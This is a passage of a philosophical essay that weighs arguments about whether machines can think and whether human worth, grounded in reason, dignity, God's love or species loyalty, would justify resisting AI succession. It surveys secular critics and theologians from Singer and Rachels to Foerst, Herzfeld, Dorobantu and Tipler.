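A brain is also a physical object with a finite history, so if physical facts can't make it true that a calculator adds, they can't make it true that a brain does. Kripke raised this point when he asked how we could tell which program a human organism runs. Ross agrees that a merely physical human being could not add, and concludes that humans are not merely physical.

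However, a materialist can argue in reverse that people add and people are physical, so some physical things add, even if nobody can yet explain how. Premise 2 would then be false, and Ross's argument would not rule out a silicon machine that adds. Both sides agree that people add, but they disagree about whether it is more certain that people are wholly physical or that physical processes are never determinate, and the quus example does not settle this.

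Brian Leftow, a philosopher of religion, suggests that the materialist could also reply that a thought may get its meaning from the brain together with its surroundings. Feser answers that this only makes the machine bigger, and that even if the machine included the whole physical universe, one could still ask whether its next output was a sum or a malfunction.

An immaterial mind may face the same problem. Kripke considered the suggestion that meaning addition is a special state, unlike any sensation or disposition, and found it "mysterious". Such a state might also be open to a quus-like interpretation. Feser replies that this objection misunderstands what the state is. Smoke can be a sign of fire, and a striped pole can be the sign of a barber's shop, but each is also a thing in its own right that might have meant something else or nothing. A concept, he says, has no nature apart from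 what it means. He argues that some signs must be like this, since otherwise every sign would need another sign to interpret it, without end.

Interpretation has to stop somewhere, and Feser is right that Kripke does not refute the idea by calling it "mysterious." But calling something a sign that needs no interpretation describes what the argument requires without explaining how anything, material or immaterial, could meet that requirement.

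Robert Pasnau, a specialist in medieval philosophy, raises a different objection to Aquinas that may also apply to Ross. A thought about a red sports car isn't red, so a thought about something immaterial need not be immaterial. Feser answers that Ross is arguing from the form of reasoning itself, not from what thoughts are about. Ross claims that a piece of reasoning has a definite logical form, as the rule it follows does, and that nothing physical could have one. This seems to answer Pasnau's objection, but Ross's argument still depends on premise 2.

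Dillard's last objection matters most for artificial minds. If thinking is not physical, and we observe only other people's bodies, how do we know what they are thinking? Feser is right that materialists face a version of this problem too. The problem is harder when we ask whether a machine thinks. An engineer who knows everything about how a machine works will find no immaterial intellect in it, just as a surgeon will find none in a patient. But each of us knows that at least one human being thinks, and it is reasonable to assume that others of the same kind do too. We can't make that inference about machines. This justifies treating people and machines differently for now, but it doesn't prove that a machine could never think.

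Ross's argument does not quite prove this either. He shows at most that physical processes are not enough for understanding. On Aquinas's view, the physical processes of the human body are not enough either, and human beings understand because they have rational souls. To exclude machines permanently, one would also need to know that no machine will ever have such a soul, and the quus example has no bearing on that.

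### Rational beings and Homo sapiens

Lee and George say that if we discovered extraterrestrials with a rational nature, we would owe them full moral respect. Their account therefore protects rational beings of every species, so the usual charge of speciesism does not fit it. It would count a many-legged alien who deliberated about right and wrong as a person, but not a perfect replica of a human being that understood nothing.

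On the natural law view, worth depends on having a rational nature, which a being either has or lacks, so greater intelligence does not give a being greater worth. A machine that reasoned a million times faster than any human would have, at best, the same worth as a newborn baby. The view therefore avoids a problem for anyone who defends humans by pointing to their intelligence, which is that a more intelligent machine would then be worth more.

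Because Lee and George ground worth in a rational nature, they have no objection to machine persons as such. A computer that could understand would have worth equal to ours. But if computers cannot understand anything, a world they had taken over would contain no knowledge, friendship or free choice, and natural-law philosophers could call AI succession a catastrophe without appealing to revelation.

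Someone who doubts Ross might still say that a machine has no nature of its own. Lee describes a human embryo as actively developing *itself* towards rational consciousness, given nourishment and a suitable environment. An untrained neural network also becomes more capable, but engineers adjust it from outside for their own purposes. This difference may not last, because engineers might build a system that directed its own development from the start. Being made by humans can't by itself prevent a machine from having its own nature, since technicians already help to make some children in laboratories, and those children have the same nature as everyone else.

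If such a system really did understand what it said and chose freely what to do, it would be strange for Lee and George to deny it the respect they would give an extraterrestrial merely because they knew who had built it. Without Ross's conclusion or something like it, they would have to ask whether each new machine can think and choose at all, just as they would ask about a visitor from another planet.

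## Is the religious preference arbitrary? Secular objections since the 1970s and the replies

Lee and George argue that anyone can discover the equal worth of human beings by reason, without scripture. Since the 1970s, several secular thinkers have argued instead that people in the West inherited this belief from religion and kept it after they stopped believing the doctrines behind it. If they are right, even an atheist who is horrified by AI succession may be relying on an idea from Genesis without realizing it.

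### Singer on dominion

Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* (1975) has a chapter on the history of speciesism called "Man's Dominion". He traces Western attitudes towards animals to the Hebrew Bible and to Greek philosophers, above all Aristotle, and says that Christianity combined the two. *Just How Liberating Is Peter Singer's Liberation of Animals*, an essay in the Catholic journal Humanum Review, complains that he puts the blame squarely on Christianity.

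Singer returns to the subject in *Ethics and the New Animal Liberation Movement* (1985), where he considers the idea that animals were "sent to us for food". He writes that Aristotle might have said something similar, but that the idea is even closer to the first chapter of Genesis, which he calls "a myth to make human beings feel their supremacy and their power".

Singer credits Christianity with extending the Romans' narrow moral concern to all human beings, though it still excluded animals. In *Practical Ethics* (1979), he explains that Christians thought killing a human was uniquely wrong because it sent an immortal soul to its eternal fate and destroyed something that belonged to God. Many people no longer hold either belief but still feel that human life is sacred.

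Even if Singer's history is accurate, it doesn't show that the attitude is mistaken. Quakers and evangelicals led much of the campaign against the slave trade, often for religious reasons, but that is no reason to doubt that slavery is wrong. The history is a problem for people who have dropped the doctrines and can't think of another reason for the attitude, but less so for believers, who still hold the doctrines.

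Dominion also differs from succession because it concerns what humans may do to creatures with lesser abilities, whereas successionists have in mind machines with greater ones. Someone could agree with everything Singer says about farming and still object to handing the world to machines.

### Rachels on Darwin

In 1838 Charles Darwin wrote in a private notebook that man, in his arrogance, thinks himself a great work that needed a deity to intervene. Darwin thought it humbler and truer to consider man "created from animals". The American philosopher James Rachels took the title of his book *Created from Animals* (1990) from this remark.

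Rachels attacks what he calls the traditional doctrine of human dignity. As Dixon, in *Darwinism and Human Dignity*, explains, this is the doctrine that humans are in a special moral category, so that morality exists mainly to protect them. Rachels thinks it rests on two ideas, that humans are in God's image and that only humans are rational. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. The first idea requires a God who actively designed human beings and made the world as a home for them.
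2. The best evidence for such a designer was that living things look designed.
3. Natural selection explains why they look designed without a designer.
4. Believers must therefore retreat to something like deism, the view that God started the universe and then left it alone. Such a God gives humans no special status.
5. Humans differ from other animals in degree, so reason doesn't put them in a separate category either.

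Rachels claims that Darwin took away the reasons for believing the doctrine, not that he proved it false. If the only witness to a suspect's alibi retracts her story, the alibi may still be true, but there is little reason left to believe it.

The usual religious reply is that evolution describes where humans came from, while the image of God is a status that God gave them. Chemical analysis can show how a banknote's paper was made, but not whether the central bank still honours the note. Likewise, a biologist could know every step between an ape-like ancestor and a modern human without knowing how God regards the result. This reply works well for people who think, as Kilner does, that the image is a standing before God. It is weaker for someone who identifies the image with reason, because biologists can study how reason evolved.

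A believer can also reject the second step. Most Jews and Christians who believe in the image of God learned about it from scripture or their community, rather than inferring it from apparent design in nature. Darwin removed one support for the doctrine, but not their main one. Rachels could fairly answer that they need some reason to trust scripture, and that the apparent design of the world used to be part of that reason.

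Evolution raises a further difficulty about where the status begins. Parents and children in every generation were much alike, so there was never an obvious first human being. The Catholic Church's official answer is that God creates each human soul directly, which leaves what Deane-Drummond (2012) calls an "ontological gap" between humans and other animals. The Church still teaches this, although Pope John Paul II accepted in 1996 that evolution was more than a hypothesis. No fossil could confirm or refute the teaching. It also makes it harder to exclude machines from the special status, because if God gave souls to bodies that natural selection had produced, the fact that engineers had produced a body would not show that God could not give it a soul.

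Others reject the fifth step. Dixon defends human dignity in naturalistic terms. Darwin himself thought that the moral sense, or conscience, was by far the most important difference between humans and other animals. If conscience is what matters, Rachels was too quick to treat every difference as small. But infants don't have a conscience yet, and a machine might have one some day.

Rachels concluded that how people should treat an individual depends on that individual's own characteristics, and McMahan's objection to natural law rests on the same view. On this view, some machines would have a claim to good treatment because of their own characteristics, but that would not entitle them to replace anyone.

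### Macklin and Pinker on dignity

In *Dignity is a useless concept* (2003), an editorial in a medical journal, the bioethicist Ruth Macklin argued that appeals to dignity are either vague restatements of more precise ideas or slogans that add nothing. She thought that where the word means anything, it means respect for persons or for their autonomy. She suggested that writers might have picked it up from religious sources, especially Catholic ones, but admitted that this could not explain its spread into secular medical ethics.

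The President's Council on Bioethics, which advised George W. Bush, responded with a 555-page volume of essays on dignity. The psychologist Steven Pinker attacked the volume in "The Stupidity of Dignity" (The New Republic, 2008). He counted 21 contributors from outside the Council's staff, including four vocal advocates of religion in public life and eleven others who worked for Christian institutions. He found it extraordinary that a scientific superpower would approach medicine through Bible stories. In 2013 the Catholic magazine America summed up the accusation as one of smuggling the image of God into secular debate under the name "dignity."

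Pinker concedes that nobody can judge an argument from its author's employer, and he goes on to make three objections to the concept:

- **Dignity is relative.** Leon Kass, the Council's first chairman, thought it undignified to lick an ice-cream cone in public, and Pinker sees nothing wrong with it.
- **People trade it for other things.** Patients who agree to a colonoscopy give up some dignity for the sake of their health.
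- **It can do harm.** Despots surround themselves with pomp, and governments persecute people for insulting the dignity of a leader or a creed.

He also notices that the essayists contradict one another. Some say slavery is wrong because it takes away a person's dignity, and others say nothing can take dignity away.

All three objections hold for dignity in the sense of composure, but most of the essayists were defending dignity in a different sense. First Things' *Steven Pinker's Stupid Tantrum* replies that dignity in bioethics means the intrinsic value of human life, not decorum. A patient in a hospital gown has lost some composure but is worth as much as before. This meaning also makes the apparent contradiction about slavery easier to resolve, because a slave-owner treats someone as if she lacked a worth that she still has.

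Pinker still has a point about the confusion. Gilbert Meilaender, a member of the Council, had already acknowledged in *Human Dignity and Public Bioethics*, published in The New Atlantis, that two notions of dignity are in tension and that the Council had not always made clear which one it meant. Readers of arguments about AI should therefore check whether the writer uses "dignity" to mean something that people can gain and lose.

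Pinker thinks "respect for the person" is what ultimately matters. A religious writer can agree and still ask why persons deserve respect. One answer, in Pinker's summary of Macklin, is that all humans have the same minimum capacity to suffer, prosper, reason and choose. But newborn babies and people in an irreversible coma lack that minimum, and machines might come to have it. So replacing "dignity" with "autonomy" doesn't resolve the old difficulties about capacities. Paul Griffiths, a Catholic theologian, made a related complaint in *The Very Autonomous Steven Pinker*, published in First Things. According to Commonweal, he argued that autonomy is no simpler a concept than dignity.

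Autonomy may also be too narrow a substitute for dignity. *Human Dignity as a Component of a Long-Lasting and Widespread Conceptual Construct* grants that people could replace the word "dignity" with "intrinsic value". But they could replace it with "autonomy" only if respecting a person's value were the same as respecting her choices. In that case, a person who sold herself into slavery would suffer no affront to her dignity, which few people except some libertarians accept. The paper adds that Macklin's method would work equally well against rights, which Bentham and Marx wanted to do without.

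*The death of dignity is greatly exaggerated* (2020), a review of the debate, found that some of Macklin's critics had misunderstood her and argued against straw men. But several philosophers have since tried to give dignity a definite meaning without bringing in God, and they disagree about whom it covers. *Dignity as recognition respect* discusses Suzy Killmister's proposal that dignity is the capacity to uphold one's own principles. Killmister accepts that infants lack dignity in this sense, though she does not exclude them from moral concern. The paper favors including infants such as Charlie Gard, a British baby whose parents fought his doctors in court over his life support.

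In *Dignitarian medical ethics*, Barclay instead holds that people confer dignity on others by treating them as equals. An infant can have this dignity, and so could a machine if people chose to treat it as an equal. But people often withhold equal treatment from the sick and frail. A religious writer may think that a person's worth should not depend on how others treat her, since someone whom everyone despises needs her worth most.

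### The Euthyphro dilemma

If people are unreliable, God may seem a better source of worth, but this invites an objection that goes back to Plato's dialogue *Euthyphro*. Socrates asks whether the gods love what is holy because it is holy, or whether it is holy because they love it. One can similarly ask whether God values human beings because of something about them.

If God values humans because of some feature they have, then that feature seems to explain their worth, and God merely recognises it. An atheist could recognise it too. And if the feature is something like reason or kindness, a machine might share it or have more of it.

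If God has no reason for preferring humans, he could just as well have chosen beetles. His preference then looks as arbitrary as an employer's preference for people who weren't born on a Tuesday, and the charge of speciesism applies to God instead of to his followers.

One reply is that God's reason is a relationship. A mother loves her daughter because the girl is her daughter, and would not swap her for a better-behaved child. That is a good reason, although it doesn't depend on her being superior to other children. Similarly, God might love humans because he made them, or because he became one of them. But the same dilemma then arises about why he chose to make humans, or to become one.

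A choice can be called arbitrary because it has no reason behind it or because it is unfair. A shopper who takes one of two identical tins has no reason to pick that one, but the choice is unobjectionable. A judge who acquits his friends is arbitrary in a worse way, because he gives them something that other defendants have a right to. If God loves humans for no particular reason, he is like the shopper unless his love deprives someone else of their due. It would deprive nobody as long as he also loved other creatures. His preference for humans would be harder to defend if machine persons existed, were just as capable of suffering, and received nothing because God had picked humans first.

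### Adams and resemblance to God

In *Finite and Infinite Goods* (1999), the philosopher Robert Adams accepts that God has reasons for loving things, but thinks the standard behind those reasons is God, not something independent of God. William Alston, another Christian philosopher, explained this kind of view by comparing God to the metal bar in Paris that used to define the metre. Other things were a metre long if they matched the bar, and nobody could sensibly ask whether the bar itself met some further standard of length.

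For Adams, a finite thing is excellent if it resembles God in a way that could give God a reason to love it. He adds the condition about love because any two things resemble each other in some respect. A tyrant whom nobody can resist resembles an all-powerful God, but not in a way that would give God a reason to love him.

This answers half of the dilemma. Kindness is good because God is kind, so God doesn't rely on a standard outside himself when he loves a kind person. This reply doesn't answer the half about machines. Believers hold that God knows everything and never makes a mistake, so a machine that knew more than any human and made fewer mistakes would seem to resemble him more than we do. Aquinas accepted the parallel conclusion that angels resemble God more than humans do.

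Adams can reply that intelligence is only part of the resemblance to God. God is also loving and just, and a brilliant machine without these qualities might be a parody of him. This reply answers the case of a machine that is merely clever. But if engineers built one that was wiser, kinder and fairer than any human being, Adams's definition would make it hard to deny that the machine was more excellent.

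Two creatures can both fall infinitely short of God and still differ, just as 1,000,000 is larger than 1 although both fall infinitely short of infinity. God's infinity therefore doesn't remove the difference, though some believers may hope it does.

Variety is a more promising reason to keep humans. Aquinas held that God made many kinds of things because no single kind could represent his goodness adequately. A human who forgives an enemy while afraid of death may resemble God in a way that an invulnerable machine couldn't. If so, a universe with only machines would have lost that resemblance, however excellent the machines were. But preserving it might require only a modest number of humans, perhaps on something like Moravec's nature preserve.

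Adams gives his best answer in an earlier paper, *Must God Create the Best?* (1972), which argues that a perfectly good God could create creatures less excellent than others he might have created. The better creatures would have no complaint, because they would never exist, and the creatures he did create could hardly complain that he had not created someone else. God's choice would not show a flaw in his character either, and it might show grace, which Adams describes as a disposition to love regardless of the merit of the person loved.

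If Adams is right, even a perfect being would have no obligation to prefer the most excellent creatures, so a successionist cannot argue that machines ought to replace humans *because* machines would be more excellent. But appealing to grace also moves Adams towards the other side of the dilemma, that the preference is arbitrary, since the excellence of the one loved doesn't fully explain gracious love.

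In *Finite and Infinite Goods*, Adams also says that people feel a special horror at acts such as murder and torture because these acts violate something sacred, the image of God in a person. A better image elsewhere would not make the violation acceptable. It would therefore be wrong for superior machines to kill humans, and also wrong to violate any machine that bore the image.

### Wolterstorff and the love of God

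The philosopher Nicholas Wolterstorff starts from the people whom accounts like these tend to neglect. In *Justice: Rights and Wrongs* (2008), he looks for something that could give every human being rights, including infants and people in the last stages of Alzheimer's disease. His argument has these steps:

1. Human rights depend on a great worth that all human beings share equally.
2. No capacity can supply it, because some human beings lack any capacity that anyone might propose.
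3. The image of God cannot supply it either, if the image consists of capacities.
4. The worth could instead come from a relationship, if every human being stood in it and could never lose it.
5. One kind of love, attachment, gives worth to the one who is loved.
6. If God loves every human being equally and permanently with this kind of love, every human being has great and equal worth.

Wolterstorff distinguishes attachment from attraction and benevolence. Attraction responds to something excellent, as when someone loves a piece of music. Benevolence aims at another's good. Attachment is a bond with a particular individual. A child may be attached to a worn-out toy rabbit even though she knows the shop sells nicer ones.

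He explains how love could give someone worth by comparing it to friendship with a good monarch. Anyone the monarch chose as a friend would gain an honour, and others might envy it. He claims that no secular account now available grounds human worth and that God's love would ground it, but he does not try to prove that God exists or loves anyone.

Wolterstorff therefore accepts the second side of the dilemma, that God does not love humans for their qualities. He can reasonably deny that this makes God's love objectionable, because people don't usually expect love to rest on comparison. They don't expect a father, for example, to love his son because the boy has better qualities than other children.

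One difficulty is explaining how love can give something worth that people other than the lover have to respect. Harry Frankfurt, a secular philosopher, argued in *The Reasons of Love* (2004) that people often find things valuable because they love them, not the other way round. But the toy rabbit's value to the child doesn't make it valuable to her neighbours, except as something that matters to her. Wolterstorff needs God's love to give humans worth that everyone has to respect. The monarch example helps somewhat, because honour from a good and important person counts for more than a child's affection, but it still seems to depend on other people already caring what the monarch thinks.

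Paul Weithman titled his critique of Wolterstorff *God's Velveteen Rabbit* (2009), after a children's story about a toy that becomes real because a boy loves it. The comparison raises another problem. Somebody who throws the rabbit on the fire wrongs the boy, not the rabbit. By analogy, a murderer would wrong God, who loved the victim, but it isn't clear why the murderer would also wrong the victim.

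Wolterstorff would say that the worth becomes the person's own. When a country makes a refugee a citizen, her rights come from the country's decision, but they are *her* rights, and an official who ignores them wrongs her. This seems right, but it works for the refugee because she is already someone whom others can wrong. Nobody could wrong the rabbit, however much the boy loved it. So it looks as if love can confer this kind of worth only on the right kind of being, in which case a feature of the loved one matters after all.

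Jordan Wessling raised a version of the Euthyphro dilemma against Wolterstorff in 2014. If God has a reason to love human beings, that reason may already give them worth, and if he has none, it is hard to see why he should love them and not other creatures. Wolterstorff's later writings partly answer this objection. He describes God as wanting friendship with human beings, which only a creature with a suitable nature could enjoy. On this view, human nature makes someone a possible friend of God, and God's desire for the friendship honours her. A child who will never be able to reason must count as a possible friend too, perhaps in a life after death.

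Nothing about attachment rules out God loving machines in the same way. If attachment need not depend on any quality of the one loved, it need not depend on being human. If God wants friends, a machine that could know and love him might become one. A machine with no mind could perhaps be dear to God as the rabbit is dear to the child, but nobody could wrong it.

As with the image of God, believers can say that no tradition teaches that God loves machines, but they cannot say that he would refuse to love a machine that was a person.

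Even so, attachment is a better reply than excellence to the argument that ten contented digital minds outweigh one human being. Someone attached to a particular person doesn't weigh her against possible replacements. If a thief took the child's rabbit and left ten better ones, he would not have made up for the loss. So if God is attached to each human being, he would not regard a superior machine as compensation for any of them, even if he loved the machine too.

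### Williams and the human prejudice

The British philosopher Bernard Williams, an atheist, defended partiality towards humans in *The Human Prejudice*, an essay published in 2006, after his death. He agrees with Singer and Rachels that humans have no special importance to the universe, but he thinks critics of human partiality often wrongly conclude that humans are therefore unimportant. If nobody occupies a cosmic point of view, humans are neither important nor unimportant from it.

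Williams's argument is a problem for Sutton, who says that the arrival of designed minds would be a great stage in the development of the universe. Williams would ask whose opinion that is. Stars and planets have no opinions, and the person who admires the sequence from stars to planets to designed minds is a human being with human ideas about what is admirable. A theist can reply that God has a view of the whole universe, but a successionist who doesn't believe in God cannot.

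Williams then argues that "because she's a human being" is not a reason like "because he's white". He says racists seldom offer a person's race as a complete reason. They usually invent a further one, such as that members of the other race are stupid or dangerous. But people openly offer "she's a human being" as a reason to help someone, and they feel no need to add anything.

That comparison isn't entirely convincing, because many racists have been open about their loyalty to their race. Even if Williams is right about how people talk, a prejudice could be so common that nobody feels the need to excuse it.

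Williams's discussion of aliens is more persuasive. He imagines benevolent, fair-minded visitors, much wiser than humans, who conclude that the best outcome requires getting rid of humanity. Some humans might accept their reasoning and help them. Williams thinks the appropriate question for these people is, "Which side are you on?" Musk asked Page nearly the same question when he asked what team Page was on.

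An obvious reply, which Singer has made in one version, is that people have asked the same question in conflicts between races and nations, where the decent response was sometimes to side with the strangers. Loyalty therefore cannot always settle what is right. Williams claims only that a human being need not justify her attachment to humanity from a standpoint that belongs to no one. Similarly, a mother who defends her child against a wise and impartial committee is not thereby mistaken about how much the child matters to the universe. Williams does not claim that loyalty always settles what is right, and he doesn't think it permits cruelty to animals.

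Williams also doubts that an impartial standpoint would be as attractive as people imagine. He suggests that someone who could take in all the suffering on earth at once, and acted on it, might well annihilate the planet. This caricatures many impartial views, which also count happiness, but it is a reasonable warning about outcomes that sound fine in the abstract.

Williams's position covers every infant and every person with a severe disability, since all of them are human. It doesn't depend on machines being stupid or unconscious. He openly favours humans because they are his own species, which Singer calls speciesism, and denies that this is wrong. The weakness of his position is that it gives reasons only to people who already feel loyal to humanity. Page could reply that he is on the side of the digital minds, and Williams could call him a traitor but couldn't show that he had overlooked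 a fact. A machine person would also have as much right to side with machines as Williams has to side with humans.

### The price of each answer

Several accounts of human worth that seem unrelated turn out to make the same choice when they face the dilemma.

| Account | Why humans matter | What it costs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lee and George | They have a rational nature. | A machine with a rational nature would be their equal. |
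| Adams, on excellence | They resemble God. | A better mind might resemble God more. |
| Kilner | God gave them a special connection with himself. | Nothing about humans explains why God chose them alone. |
| Wolterstorff | God is attached to each of them. | God could be attached to machines too, and his love has to bind people who don't share it. |
| Williams | They are our own kind. | The reason has no force for anyone outside the group, or for a human who changes sides. |

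The first two answer the dilemma by saying that humans have a valuable feature, and the next two by saying that God's choice comes first. Williams avoids it by leaving God out, but he faces a similar dilemma about why anyone should be loyal to humanity. He answers that this loyalty needs no further justification.

A believer can accept part of each horn of the dilemma. When Ann marries Ben, she has reasons to find him lovable, though the same reasons would apply to thousands of other men. Her reasons make sense of her choice but don't require it. Once she has chosen, she doesn't have to reconsider whenever she meets a cleverer or kinder man. If God's love for humanity is like this, humans need a nature that makes them capable of friendship with God, but they don't need to be the best creatures with such a nature. Adams's idea of grace and Wolterstorff's idea of friendship both suggest this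 view.

This seems the best religious answer to the charge of arbitrariness, and it does not depend on machines being worthless. But a believer who argues this way cannot claim that humans are the only creatures God could have chosen, just as Ann cannot claim that Ben was the only man worth marrying. The comparison also fails in one respect, because Ann has promised not to marry anyone else, while few theologians think that God has promised to befriend only one kind of creature.

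## Theologians on whether a machine could bear the image of God

In the 1990s a theologian went to work in a robotics laboratory, and it began to seem less remote that God might befriend more than one kind of creature. Religious writers have disagreed about machines ever since. Some would accept a robot into the community of persons, and one physicist expected machines to replace our species and then resurrect the dead. Others say that no machine will ever equal a human being in worth.

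### Foerst and the robot Cog

Rodney Brooks and his colleagues at MIT began building a robot called Cog in 1993. It had a head, a torso, arms and cameras for eyes, but no legs. Brooks thought a humanlike mind needs a humanlike body and people to learn from, so the researchers wanted Cog to learn as an infant does, by handling objects and interacting with adults. Cog never came close to the abilities of a small child. Anne Foerst, a German Lutheran theologian who had also studied computer science, joined the laboratory as a theological adviser.

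In *Cog, a Humanoid Robot, and the Question of the Image of God* (*Zygon*, 1998), Foerst takes the image of God to be God's promise to begin and maintain a relationship with human beings, not a quality that humans have and other things lack. Inspecting Cog could not show whether God had extended this promise to it, as with any standing that God confers.

Mary Gerhart and Allan Melvin Russell replied in the same journal with *Cog Is to Us as We Are to God*. If the analogy in the title holds, Cog is in the image of its makers and resembles God at most indirectly. But Genesis says that Seth was in Adam's image, and most readers have concluded that he was in God's image too.

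Foerst turned from the image to personhood in her book *God in the Machine* (2004). She argues that being human is a matter of biology, while being a person means belonging to a community whose members treat one another as persons. In her view, God gives every human being a place in such a community, but people have often refused it to slaves, foreigners and the disabled. She thinks that any test strict enough to exclude robots will also exclude some humans. She had also seen people respond warmly to Kismet, a robotic head with big eyes and movable lips that Cynthia Breazeal built at MIT, even when they knew how it worked.

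Foerst is right about tests of ability, but a test of descent would exclude robots without excluding any infant, and a believer who thinks God chose a family will consider descent relevant. The reactions to Kismet are weak evidence, because children also love toy rabbits. A community that treats a machine as a person might be mistaken, and if the machine experiences nothing, the community is giving it attention that a lonely human being could have had.

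Foerst's argument also supports AI succession less than it may seem to. She wants to add members to a community, and accepting new members does not mean handing the community over to them.

### Herzfeld and what a relationship requires

Noreen Herzfeld, who trained in computer science and theology, also prefers a relational reading, but it makes her more worried about robots. In *In Our Image* (2002), she matches three readings of the image with different ideas of AI. She links the substantive reading to early researchers who wrote programs to reason with symbols, because they were trying to reproduce a capacity. The functional reading fits researchers who cared about what a program did, such as playing chess or diagnosing diseases. She pairs the relational reading with Turing's conversation test and robots like Cog, which are about relationships.

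Herzfeld suspects that people want humanlike machines because they long for someone other than themselves to relate to. She fears that the machines will take the place of God and other people, and so become idols. This is a fair worry about how people use machines, but it doesn't settle whether a machine could bear the image of God.

*The Artifice of Intelligence* (2023) comes closer to settling it. Herzfeld takes from Karl Barth four marks of a genuine encounter between two people:

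1. They look each other in the eye.
2. They speak to each other and listen.
3. They help each other.
4. They do all this gladly.

A chatbot can produce the words of a conversation, but it has no face, and the help goes in one direction because it needs nothing from the person it helps. Herzfeld doubts that a computer could do anything gladly, since that takes feeling and will. She also stresses the body. Christians believe that God took a body to meet people, so it would be odd if relationships didn't need bodies.

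A robot can have a face, and engineers could make one that needs help. The harder conditions for a robot to meet are gladness and listening, as opposed to processing sound. Both seem to require consciousness, so Herzfeld's case against machines depends heavily on her view that computers are not conscious.

The four marks would exclude many humans if they were required for bearing the image. A two-month-old baby will look its mother in the eye, but it cannot hold a conversation or help her. Barth meant the marks to describe what human life together should be like, and Herzfeld can reasonably say that a baby is meant for such a life even before it can take part. But then failing to show the marks does not by itself prove that a being lacks the image, and Herzfeld needs another reason to think that machines are not meant for such a life too.

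Foerst and Herzfeld disagree partly about what a relationship is. Foerst thinks of it as something God begins, while Herzfeld thinks it requires two partners who respond to each other.

### Dorobantu and the value of human limits

Marius Dorobantu, a Romanian theologian at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, asks what would still make humans distinctive if AI could do everything people can do. In *Human-Level, but Non-Humanlike* (2021), he argues that such an AI would probably still be very unlike us. Human intelligence developed in bodies that get hungry, fall ill and depend on other people. A machine might solve the same problems without that history, and it would then have little need of anyone and little to lose by trusting them. Dorobantu thinks personal relationships require vulnerability, so a machine could match human abilities and still be incapable of the relationships in which he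 locates the image of God.

*Cognitive Vulnerability, Artificial Intelligence, and the Image of God in Humans*, from the same year, extends the idea to the mind. People make mistakes in logic, can't read one another's thoughts and often misjudge their own. Dorobantu suggests that some of these limits, which an engineer might regard as faults to remove, help make love and faith possible. For example, a woman who could read her husband's mind would never need to trust him.

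Grounding the image of God in vulnerability is better than grounding it in reason, because it doesn't leave out infants. It also removes the worry that a cleverer machine would bear the image more fully. But a rabbit is vulnerable too, so vulnerability must be only part of the answer.

It also isn't clear that advanced machines would be so rational. Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz, two cognitive scientists, reported in 2023 that the language model GPT-3 made a well-known human mistake. Given a description of a politically active woman named Linda, it rated her as more likely to be a bank teller *and* a feminist than to be a bank teller, which is impossible. The model may have picked up the answer from its training text, where the puzzle is common. Still, systems that learn from human writing can acquire some human faults, and engineers could add others deliberately. Dorobantu could answer that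 copying a mistake is not the same as having something to lose. That seems right, but it again raises the question of whether there is anyone inside the machine who could have something to lose.

Dorobantu leaves the question open. *Could Robots Become Religious?* (2024) gives evolutionary and psychological reasons to doubt that robots would take up religion by themselves, but it doesn't treat a religious robot as theologically impossible. His book *Artificial Intelligence and the Image of God* (2025) continues the search for an account of humanity that doesn't depend on superior intelligence. If he is right about what machines will lack, AI succession would replace humans with more intelligent machines that don't have the human capacity to love.

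### Believers who welcome a different future

Other religious thinkers want humanity to become something quite different. The most influential is Pierre Teilhard de Chardin (1881–1955), a French Jesuit and palaeontologist. He believed that evolution moves towards greater complexity and, with it, greater consciousness. He thought human minds had already formed a layer of thought around the earth, which he called the noosphere. He expected it to converge on a final unity, the Omega Point, which he identified with Christ. In *The Formation of the Noosphere* (1947), he counted the new electronic computers among the things helping humanity to think together.

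Teilhard and Sutton both describe a universe that develops in great stages, but Teilhard's computers serve a human community rather than succeed it. He also insisted that true union makes its members more distinct, as a good marriage can make each partner more fully themselves. People therefore reach Omega as persons, and a universe of machines without humans was not what he hoped for. He envisioned transformation, although his confidence that evolution has a direction goes well beyond what most biologists would accept.

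Ilia Delio, an American Franciscan sister and theologian, applies Teilhard's ideas to AI in *Re-Enchanting the Earth* (2020). She criticises transhumanists who want to upgrade individuals and escape death, and hopes instead for a posthuman life in which technology connects people more deeply. Like the transhumanists, she favours transforming humans. She does not think human nature is fixed, which makes it hard to say when a changed humanity would have stopped being human. The bishops at Chalcedon would have had an answer, since they held that human nature keeps its own properties even in its union with God.

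Frank Tipler, a physicist at Tulane University, comes much closer to accepting succession. In *The Physics of Immortality* (1994), he argued that intelligent life would spread through the universe and steer its final collapse, releasing unlimited energy for computation. *Homo sapiens* would have died out long before then. Tipler did not think this much of a loss, because he believed that what matters about us is our ability to think and feel, not the shape of our bodies. Near the end, computers would have enough power to simulate everyone who had ever lived. Tipler called this simulation the resurrection of the dead.

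Tipler expects machines to replace humanity as a species and then to bring back individual humans as simulations. Whether the dead would really return depends on whether a perfect simulation of a person is that person or only a copy. His theory also requires the universe to collapse eventually, but in 1998 two teams of astronomers found that its expansion is speeding up, which is evidence against a collapse. Without one, machines could still replace humanity, but the resurrection he predicts would not follow.

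The Mormon Transhumanist Association, founded in Utah in 2006, builds on a more traditional hope. Joseph Smith, the founder of the Latter-day Saint movement, taught in 1844 that God was once as humans are now and that humans can become gods. The association thinks technology may help bring this about. One of its founders, Lincoln Cannon, argues that if we trust humanity to survive long enough to become godlike, we should also trust that others have done so before us. He thinks they would probably be compassionate, since beings with that much power and no compassion tend to destroy themselves. Cannon assumes a lot about civilisations nobody has seen. But the gods he holds up as a model help others to rise, and a superior race that simply replaced its creators would not live up to that model.

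The association does not speak for The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints. Gerrit W. Gong, an apostle of the church, gave a more cautious speech at a conference in Athens, according to Church News' *A vision of the best outcome for people of faith* (2026). He hoped for AI with a "moral compass" that would help people flourish. He said that humans would not reach their full potential until they, "and not any technology", took responsibility for their future.

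The Christian Transhumanist Association, another small American group, says in its affirmation of beliefs that God's mission includes transforming and renewing humanity. Its members think technology, together with following Christ, will help people "become more human", which is nearly the opposite of wanting machines to take over from people.

Most of these believers, then, want to transform humans. Tipler is the exception, and even he promises to give them back.

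### What American Protestants affirm and deny

The Christian transhumanists' hope conflicts directly with a document that the Ethics & Religious Liberty Commission (ERLC), the public-policy arm of the Southern Baptist Convention, issued in 2019. More than 70 leaders signed *Artificial Intelligence: An Evangelical Statement of Principles*, which appears in full in the ERLC's *The Work of Our Hands*, a later guide for churches. The signers deny that AI will make people "more or less human". They also say that:

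- God made each human being in his image, with equal worth, and people should not assign technology human identity, dignity or moral agency.
- Humans cannot and should not hand over their moral responsibility to "any form of AI that will ever be created".
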